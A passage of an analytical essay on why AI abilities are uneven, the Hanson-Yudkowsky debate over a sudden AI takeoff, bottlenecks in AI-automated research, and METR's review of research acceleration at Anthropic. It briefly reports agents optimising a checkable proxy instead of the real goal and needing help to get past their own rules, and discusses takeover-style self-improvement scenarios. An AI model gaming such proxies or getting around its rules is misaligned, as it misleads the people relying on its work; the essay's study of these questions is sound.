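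The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and 2,996 of its solutions exactly matched the program's. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed when he gave it a board that was already solved. The model assigned a probability of over 97% to its first mistakes.

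The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards used in training probably included none. The model did see nearly solved boards at the end of every solution, but only after a long series of moves. It had apparently learned how solutions to scrambled boards continue, but not the aim of the game.

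Bhatia notes that human learners do the opposite and fail on hard boards. The model's results look absurd only to someone who thinks of a nearly solved board as a simpler version of a scrambled one. Scrambled boards were more familiar to the model than the nearly solved one.

A small model trained only on puzzles may not be a good guide to commercial models, which learn from far more varied material and can check their moves step by step. However, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes failures on a sliding puzzle by much larger models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its author is certain that training on such puzzles would fix the problem. The worry is that the rest of their training did not help the models with such a simple task.

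### How training leaves gaps

Bhatia's model failed where it lacked data. Gans explains how this could happen across many subjects by comparing a model's knowledge to a bridge. Each pylon is a task the model has learned, and the planks between pylons sag more on longer spans. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore run into a model's weak areas more often than its average quality suggests.

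Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. Every span is safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the long ones. Similarly, more data could reduce a model's errors everywhere but leave it just as uneven in relative terms.

Gans assumes that an AI system can only fill in between things it has learned, and can't learn a general rule that covers a whole subject. His model therefore can't be used to test whether AI systems learn such rules. The full mathematical version also places the pylons at random, whereas developers collect more data on the tasks their customers want. People who mainly use AI for popular tasks such as coding may therefore spend most of their time on short spans between pylons.

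Karpathy's essay *Verifiability* (2025) offers a reason why some tasks get more training than others. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks repeatedly and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. This works best when the model can start again after each failure, make many attempts and have each one checked automatically. A computer can check the answer to a sum or run a test on code, so models improve quickly at mathematics and programming. It is much harder to write a program that can tell whether a website about poetry is dull.

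This fits the gaps in taste and judgement that Mollick found. The agents' 12 screenshots also show what can go wrong when a system replaces a vague goal with one it can check. But checkability doesn't fully explain the uneven abilities. A computer can easily check a finished jigsaw, yet August found the models hopeless at jigsaws. For a model to do a task well, a developer also has to think the task is worth the effort, or train the model on something similar.

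A limited amount of training could make this worse. Shu and Wei treat training as a fixed total amount of adjustment, divided between many abilities. They prove that giving one ability a larger share lowers the guaranteed minimum improvement in the others, unless training that ability also helps them. Their theory also covers abilities that training hardly rewards. If 99% of a model's training rewards predicting the next word and 1% rewards sticking to a long plan, an ability that helps only with planning would get about a hundredth of the adjustment it would get if all the training rewarded planning.

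Shu and Wei predict that making models bigger without changing what they are rewarded for in training will leave their abilities uneven, and that adding a reward for a neglected ability will revive it. They report no experiments testing these predictions. Their theorem also assumes a fixed budget, but AI companies have been spending more each year. Coding can therefore take a larger share of training while every other ability still gets more training than before.

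### Are some abilities missing altogether?

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think that some abilities are weak because training data contain few traces of them. Text and images record what people said and did, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach. They believe the missing abilities include monitoring one's own work, switching strategies, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings.

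For example, researchers asked leading models of late 2025 to write a web app with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but they often included positions that are impossible in chess, even though the apps already used a chess library that could have detected the mistake. One model kept trying the same approach despite repeated feedback.

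Mineault and colleagues also compared how success falls as tasks get longer. The best models went from completing half of the software tasks that take a person 4 minutes (GPT-4) to half of those that take 16 hours (Anthropic's Mythos, in 2026). The shape of the decline in success hardly changed. Suppose a person and an AI model both complete half of all 90-minute tasks. By the fitted curves, the person would complete about 20% of 16-hour tasks and the model about 3%. If the chance of ruining the job were the same in every minute, either would complete about one in 1,600.

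Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they notice their errors and recover from them. But some of the difference may come from the mix of people in the data. A group that includes both experts and people who lack the necessary skills will fail many short tasks and still complete some long ones, even if nobody is especially good at recovering from errors.

Developers may also overlook these weaknesses because they rarely test for them. Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks that companies reported when launching three leading models in late 2025. Only two clearly tested abilities on the missing list, ARC-AGI-2 for flexibility and a customer-service test for social reasoning. However, the flexibility that the ARC puzzles test seems to have been easier to produce than the researchers suggested. In August 2026 they cited the puzzles as a case where models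 still struggle, but by November Astra had scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-2.

### Which gaps have closed, and how?

In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, abilities are separate, so each gap should last until developers work on it. In the "deep" world, one ability drives the rest, so many gaps should shrink together, including ones nobody worked on.

| Weak spot | Earlier result | Latest result |
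|---|---|---|
| Counting the letters in a word | Well-known failure before reasoning models | Solved |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 3% in May 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Under 1% in March 2026 | 70% to 79% on the standard setup in November 2026 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 |
| Steep decline in success on longer tasks | Present in GPT-4 | Same shape in Mythos in 2026 |
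| Jigsaw puzzles | | Very poor in July 2026 |
| Noticing when work is dull or finished | | Still weak in November 2026 |

Letter counting is the best evidence for a shared ability. Models receive words as tokens, which do not directly show the spelling, and for years they could not reliably count the Rs in "strawberry". In *Ethan Mollick*, a Sana Labs interview, Mollick names letter counting and olympiad mathematics as two weak spots that disappeared with reasoning models. The two tasks have almost nothing in common except that working step by step helps with both. A model can spell a word out and then count the letters, just as it can write out a proof and check each line.

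The freelance projects support this too, because they cover many kinds of work and the best score rose about sixteenfold in a year. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, saw improvement "across the board on every task" when he tried Fable's first version in June. But companies buy practice tasks from many industries, so they may have closed many gaps by working on each of them. Mowshowitz also thinks Fable 5.2 is hardly better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes and is worth using mainly for difficult or long tasks.

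The ARC results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The games are unfamiliar to the model, which should make them a good test of a shared ability. But they come from a famous benchmark with public examples, so developers had both a reason to train models on similar games and the material to do it.

The table of ten domains contains both patterns. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose by six points and on-the-spot reasoning by seven, as we would expect if both benefited from step-by-step reasoning. Vision and hearing also improved, but OpenAI had to give its models the ability to process images and sound. Almost everything else got better too, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero, when it would have risen if the gains had come purely from a shared ability.

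Gaps in ability can also close together without a general ability behind them. Mollick (2025) argues in *The Shape of AI* that one weak step can hold up a whole range of work, so fixing it makes many tasks possible at once. For example, a model that reads images badly will do poorly at jigsaws, reading charts and checking the layout of a web page, and better vision would help with all three. Someone who saw these tasks improve together might mistake the change for a gain in general intelligence.

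Past progress suggests that gaps with the same cause close together. Step-by-step reasoning closed one group, and better vision would probably close another, including the inability to solve jigsaws. Training a model on jigsaws alone might teach it to solve them sooner, but its success would be weaker evidence that its vision had improved.

It is harder to say what would close the gaps in taste and judgement. Developers could train a model to notice that a website is dull if they had a reliable way to score dullness, perhaps by collecting many people's opinions. But a model trained on a score may learn to raise it without getting better at the skill the score is meant to measure, which is the problem Mollick's agents had with the 12 screenshots.

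## Would a general form of intelligence arrive suddenly?

Many of the gaps that AI has closed in recent years seem to have had common causes. If the remaining gaps also share a cause, removing it could improve many abilities at once, and whoever did so first might leave everyone else far behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a long debate about this possibility in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and debated it in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI system becoming vastly more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours.

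Both men expected AI to transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether one small team could take over most of it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the answer depends on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He meant insights into a mind's design, which he called its architecture, rather than the knowledge and skills it contains, which he called its content.

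In Yudkowsky's scenario, a team finds one such insight and builds an AI system around it. The system then finds further insights faster than all other researchers combined, redesigns itself to use them, and learns most of what the world knows in a few weeks. Computer speed does not count as an insight here, because every AI team has computers.

Suppose an AI system needs to be 100 times better at research than its rivals to pull away from them. If one insight provides that gain, the team that finds it has the full lead at once. If the same gain takes 463 improvements of 1% each, a team that keeps its latest improvement secret is only 1% ahead.

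### Yudkowsky's reasons and Hanson's replies

Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting large insights. One was the general factor in human test scores, which suggests that a single feature of a mind can improve everything it does. Hanson answered that the correlations between scores could arise in other ways. For example, if people who are good with words tend to have children with people who are good with numbers, the children will often inherit both talents, even if the two are unrelated in the brain. Abilities might also help one another, or all depend on some general resource in brain chemistry.

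This reply holds up well, because test scores alone cannot show whether a single ability produces them. Hanson also saw little reason to think that people with high scores have a design feature in their brains that other people lack.

Yudkowsky's second reason was that people make systematic reasoning errors, which suggests that a better design is possible. At Jane Street he cited the four-card problem, which most people fail despite having billions of neurons. Hanson replied that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that these errors may do little harm in everyday choices. The experiments partly support him, because most people easily solve the same problem when it is about drinking ages. Cheaper computing would also make future minds more reliable without new insight into their design.

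Yudkowsky also used science as an example, because inventing it led to progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson thought that science needed enough people who could communicate with one another, and that people had probably tried similar things many times on too small a scale. Science shows that a general method can have enormous effects, but it did not require a new kind of brain, and its users gained by sharing their results.

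Yudkowsky also noted that the researchers trying to build general AI concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson pointed out that they were a tiny minority of AI researchers, and that universities discourage the large projects needed to put a lot of knowledge into one system. The choices of such a small group were not strong evidence about which approach would succeed.

### Hanson's case for many small advances

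Hanson's first reason came from research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Widely useful inventions are rarer and usually need many smaller inventions to support them. Intelligence is useful for almost every mental task, so he thought a single insight that improved all of it would be exceptionally rare.

He also looked at the three largest changes in human history: the appearance of humans, farming and industry. None of them immediately allowed a much larger population, but each made the population or economy grow faster afterwards. He concluded that they mainly helped innovations spread.

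His other reasons came from AI. Experienced researchers told him that supposedly new designs usually rearranged old ones. Most successes had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods on a larger scale. Doug Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, a program he wrote and Yudkowsky admired, that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand.

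Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's work as a historical test of whether a small team could pull ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968, his team could show an audience of a thousand professionals the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small team could pull ahead this way, Engelbart's had an excellent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

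Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not its brains, whereas an AI system could improve its own thinking. To show how a steady process can produce a sudden change, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. A few extra bricks of uranium can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each split causes an average of 0.9994 more, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its size after 10,000 rounds, but at an average of 1.0006 it grows about four hundredfold.

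Fermi's nuclear pile shows that a threshold can exist, but not that AI has one. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer would start the reaction, and nobody has an equivalent formula for AI. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else.

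### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's two remaining reasons concern chimpanzees. Their line separated from ours only a few million years ago, and the two species share about 95% of their genetic material, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a small change to a brain can have such large consequences, perhaps a small change to an AI system could too. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number with 90% of the digits right, which does not get you 90% of the way to reaching the person.

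Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives another version of the argument. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Only the second increase led to technology. Making AI models larger might likewise bring mostly modest gains and one enormous gain.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky asked why nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson replied that most animals cannot be domesticated, and that chimpanzees who followed orders could do many laboratory jobs. This did not really answer Yudkowsky, who wanted to know whether chimpanzees could make discoveries.

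Hanson's better reply was that culture accumulates. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, and their free hands and wide travels gave them more uses for what they learned. Each generation could start from what earlier ones knew. He thought culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of the abilities that support it. Chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to share in the gains, but people who came late to farming and industry could copy those who started earlier.

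In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland that helps explain this threshold. If each person who learns a skill from another has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the skill lasts an average of 10 attempts until someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100, but going from 50% to 55% only raises it from 2 to 2.2. A small improvement in copying can therefore matter much more in a species that already copies accurately.

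A reader objected that skills differ in difficulty, so if easy skills become teachable before hard ones, the number of skills people can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point but expected accurate copying to matter more when some skills build on others.

Culture can explain how humans became so powerful without a great leap in individual intelligence, but the change was still abrupt. The argument would therefore still support a sudden takeoff if AI had a similar threshold ahead of it. AI has probably passed this one, because language models learn from the written record of human culture and developers can copy a trained model exactly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concludes that the sudden rise of humans had causes peculiar to evolution, because animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose it when they die,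 and evolution keeps only slight changes in the mix of inherited traits.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different reply. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company's sales would leap once it set one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

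Yudkowsky answered that brains selected for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power stations. He thought this deep generality was what chimpanzees lacked. He considered models such as GPT-3 broad but shallow, so their steady progress did not show that deeper generality would also come gradually.

Ngo tested Christiano's reply by splitting it into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and a 30% chance to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, so a reader asked why he had not moved much further towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo said that after following an argument down several levels, he was no longer confident that it was about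 the right thing.

Another reader argued that what developers select for matters more than how clever they are, and that they do select for useful intelligence. This is a fair defence of Christiano, but developers train models most heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models have had less training in judgement and in learning on the job, so developers could still have neglected some abilities, as evolution neglected culture.

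### One method or many

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two models of general intelligence. On the compact model, a single method that is not made up of narrower ones works well on real-world problems. On the ensemble model, general ability comes from combining many narrow methods, including new ones that the mind creates for new problems.

The essay uses each model of intelligence to infer how fast takeoff would be. If intelligence is compact, getting better at predicting one kind of event improves predictions about everything else, so every advance is widely useful and attracts more investment. If it is an ensemble, each domain needs its own work, and far-superhuman AI might never be worth its cost. The essay argues that human intelligence looks more like an ensemble, partly because the brain has specialised areas for faces. Experience also narrows what these areas can do.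 Babies of six months tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

Both inferences need extra assumptions, because either kind of intelligence could arrive slowly or suddenly.

| | Gradual progress | Sudden progress |
|---|---|---|
| One general method | Researchers know the method, and ability grows with computing power and data | Someone discovers the method late, and it works well on existing computers |
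| Many specialised parts | Each part is useful alone, or people can do the work of missing parts | The whole is nearly useless until the last part works |

Deep learning could belong in the top left cell, because takeoff can be slow even if the method is compact. AI Impacts points out that if researchers already have the one method they need, the remaining task is probably to get enough hardware, which people would usually expect to be gradual.

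The bottom right cell needs no general method. If a job needs ten skills, and an AI system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 5% of the time at the tenth, it will complete about 5% of its jobs. Raising the tenth skill to 99% would increase that to about 90%. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the image of a machine that gains most of its power from its last gear.

How sudden this is depends on how quickly the last skill improves and whether people can work around it. If the system succeeded at the tenth skill 50% of the time, it would already complete 46% of its jobs. AI Impacts also notes that people can often do the part of a job that a machine does badly, so companies benefit before they can automate all of it. Even so, a very uneven system can be far better than it needs to be at other skills by the time its weakest skill is good enough. For example, when self-driving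 cars are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles.

Hanson accepted one case of this kind in the debate with Yudkowsky. He expected people to one day scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. A nearly correct copy might do nothing useful, while a correct one would have all the person's skills. If computers were cheap enough by then, the first team to succeed could make a huge number of copies. Hanson thought the brain contained millions of algorithms, so in this case they would all arrive at once.

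A reader of the essay suggested a possibility between the two models, a "universally adaptable" mind that uses special-purpose methods but can create new ones for almost any task. Getting better at chess would not improve its cooking, but getting better at creating methods would help it learn every later skill faster. The author replied that the ensemble model was mostly meant to describe this kind of mind. If so, an ensemble could also benefit from improvements that carry over to many domains, which makes the inference to a slow takeoff much weaker.

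### Is a simple core still missing?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in 2015 that the brain's cortex starts out as a mostly uniform learning machine. He cited the rewired ferrets, blind people who find their way by echoes, and the fact that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a human brain. He therefore expected AI to become general through simple learning methods on fast hardware, instead of through modules that engineers design one by one. His evidence about the cortex was weaker than he thought, since rewired areas may keep doing much the same work on new inputs, but his expectation about AI did not depend on the brain being so uniform.

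Cannell did not conclude that takeoff would be sudden. He thought the evidence of the preceding four years favoured Hanson. This surprised a reader, who thought of Hanson as closer to the modular view, but Cannell's position was consistent, because if a simple method is already known, progress depends on hardware and training, and many groups can improve both.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected gradual change for a more general reason. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so people will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and these will already change the world. He proposed a test using the world economy, which currently doubles in about 25 years. In a slow takeoff, the economy would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about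 19% a year, compared with just under 3% now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Past technologies mostly support the view that progress is gradual. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But smooth progress on one measure can still look sudden on another. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI system whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 might lead only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation could delay the economic effects of weaker systems, so there might be little visible warning before stronger ones arrive.

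Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in June 2025 that takeoff would be much more sudden. Like Cannell, he starts from the view that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, but he thinks nobody has yet discovered how. He argues that the method must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome, and because little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. In his view, language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and developers are making up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

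Byrnes expects that a system with the core could learn to match a human on hardware equivalent to about one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once such a system was clearly relevant to general AI, taking it far beyond human ability would require at most about 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years of calendar time. *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for a similar step.

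He attributes the short gap to how the new system would learn. Language models easily acquire human knowledge by imitating text, so they are useful long before they surpass people. A system that had to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, would be useless for a long time. By the time it reached human level, it would already have the means to go further. This could happen without AI improving itself, although self-improvement could make it faster.

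Readers of his essay raised several objections:

- **Hardware:** One reader estimated that a brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about 100 terabytes at one byte each, whereas a gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. This is not decisive, because a computer might not need one number for every connection.
- **Existing designs:** Several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, perform about as well but not much better. Perhaps most of the gains come from scale, and no much better design is waiting. Another reader replied that all of these designs might share the same weakness.
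- **Timing:** If language models turn out to be a dead end, neuroscientists' long failure to find the core gives little reason to expect it soon. Against this, a training run with roughly as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, so researchers can now afford many experiments at that scale.
- **Imitation:** Byrnes thinks that imitating text limits language models to roughly what people already know. A reader pointed out that developers also reward models for answers that a computer can check, which could take them further.

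The last objection is serious, because a model that learns from checked answers does not depend only on what people have written. But even if this training takes language models well beyond what people know, a better way of learning may still exist. Byrnes also predicted that language models would never run a large company unaided, which remains a harder test than proving theorems. Mollick's agents could build hundreds of virtual worlds, but they needed outside help to get past their own rules.

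### How the predictions have fared

Neither man in the 2008 debate predicted AI as it developed, but they disagreed clearly about several things that people can now check.

| Subject | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc's hand-entered facts | A promising approach | Almost no chance | Models learned from text instead |
| Copies of human brains | Slightly more likely than AI to come first | AI would come first | AI came first |
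| Computing power | Very important | A human-level mind might run on a 2008 desktop computer | Progress depended on vastly more computing |
| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | A good enough design could do without much of it | Language models depend on human writing |
| Improvements by rival teams | Designs would converge, and improvements would spread | Different designs would make sharing hard | Most leading models came to use transformers |

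Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and about brain copies. Hanson was right about computing power, human knowledge and sharing, which matter more for whether one team could get far ahead of the others. The computing power used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky's estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one, but he also expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware.

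Games provide some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the need for accumulated human knowledge is a weak barrier to AI progress. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself, which is much harder in medicine or business.

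The breadth of language models does not fully fit either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view implied that something like GPT-3 should not exist, because it learned many skills without separate engineering for each. But Yudkowsky did not clearly predict this in the 2008 texts either. Simple methods and large amounts of data have produced much broader ability than hand-built modules have. This counts against the idea that engineers must build general intelligence one module at a time, whether or not a trained network develops specialised parts of its own.

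The size of the important insights is harder to judge. The transformer looks like a large one, because a single simple idea improved systems for text, images and speech. But turning it into today's models took years of engineering and huge spending, and Sam Altman of OpenAI attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred small improvements. The Google researchers who invented the transformer also published it, so their rivals could use it.

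Recent progress has been very fast, but several companies have shared in it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both made most of their gains on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within the same few months of 2026. Hanson expected rapid growth spread across many competitors, and so far the results fit that better than rapid growth by one small team.

A sudden advance is still possible, because this record mostly covers one family of methods. The most likely final piece for current systems may be the ability to keep learning after training, which they still largely lack. If that ability worked well from the start, one copy of a model could learn a job and pass the skill to every other copy. One reader of Byrnes's essay hoped such systems would learn badly before they learned well, so people could see what was coming. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect this, because even a model that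 learned a little on the job would be worth selling.

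## Do uneven abilities slow AI research done by AI?

AI could also accelerate its own development without new insight into how minds work. Developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments. If this helps them build a better model sooner, that model can help them more with the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two such loops. In one, better algorithms affect how quickly researchers find further ones. In the other, better algorithms make models more capable, so the models can do more of the research.

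Whether the loop speeds up depends partly on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If every doubling needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months, and progress slows down.

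The speed of AI research done by AI also depends on which parts of the work the models do well. Research involves choosing what to try, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If a model is very good at most of these but poor at one, people still have to do that one at human speed.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 0.9 days of AI work and 10 days of human work, so research goes about 9 times as fast (100 / 10.9). If AI does 99% of the work, the project takes 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 days, and research goes about 50 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

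Average ability is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a project will finish. In the first case, the average speed-up is about 90 times, but a system that did everything 10 times as fast would finish the project sooner.

The figure of 9 already assumes that people move to the bottleneck. In a laboratory where 90 people write code and 10 choose experiments, having AI take over the coding doesn't speed up research if the coders find nothing else to do, because the same 10 people still choose the same number of experiments. The laboratory gets the full gain only if most of the coders start choosing experiments and do it as well as the original 10. It could also hire more people who are good at it.

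A company can also reorganise its work around what AI does well. For example, it might replace an expert's reading of messy results with a standard test that a model can run. If this let AI do half of the remaining 10%, research would go about 17 times as fast instead of 9.

A strong skill can sometimes make up for a weak one. For example, a researcher with good judgement might test only the best of ten ideas, while a model with poor judgement but very fast coding could test all ten.

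### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of one input to another rises when the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. A taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road, so its elasticity is close to zero, however cheap cars become. A household that can heat its rooms with either gas or electricity has a high elasticity.

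The bottleneck calculation assumes an elasticity of zero. The standard formula for other values, written σ, is:

speed-up = (0.9 × 100^(σ − 1) + 0.1)^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 100^0.9. The table also gives the results for 99%.

| Elasticity | AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast | AI does 99% of the work 100 times as fast | AI does 90% of the work instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
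| 0 | 9 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 84 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | 95 | no limit |
| 2 | 90 | 99 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1, the work that AI can't do limits how fast research can go. At 1 or above there is no such limit, because a laboratory can make up for any shortage by doing more of what AI does well.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 and separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the top row of the table, even unlimited efficiency raises the speed-up only from 9 to 10, while reducing the human share from 10% to 1% raises it to 50.

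### How the last gap can cause a jump

A bottleneck can keep AI progress from speeding up research much for years, until research suddenly accelerates. Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks, and AI gets ten times faster at each of them every year. AI starts out as fast as people at nine of the tasks but a thousand times slower at the tenth. People do the tenth task until AI is as fast as they are.

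| Year | AI's speed on nine tasks (people = 1) | AI's speed on the tenth | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 99 |

In year 3, the last column alone would suggest that progress had nearly stopped. A year later, research is ten times as fast, even though no skill improved faster than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the values in the last column would be 1, 7, 28, 61 and 606, so progress would slow less before the jump.

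The example leaves out the feedback loop. Faster research would also speed up the improvement of every skill, which would make the jump sharper. The example also assumes that AI lags badly at only one task. If AI instead caught up with people on a different task every few months, the gains would come in smaller steps.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

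The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

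Well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have clear answers. Benchmarks limited to such tasks leave out deciding which problem to work on and noticing that a result is dull or misleading, and AI models are weaker at both. METR is uncertain how far the benchmark gains extend to wider abilities. A single overall score also can't show whether the weakest skills are catching up.

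METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up a great deal while people still did some of the crucial work.

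METR (2026) had objected in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The November team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster.

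### Anthropic's own threshold

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible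 that they had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

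### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to be far more than twice as productive. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If each accounted for half of past progress and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
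2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Labour must then become 4 to 9 times as productive, if experiment compute grows no faster than before.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is now about 10 times.

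This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. But such reports are weak evidence, and in its May review METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

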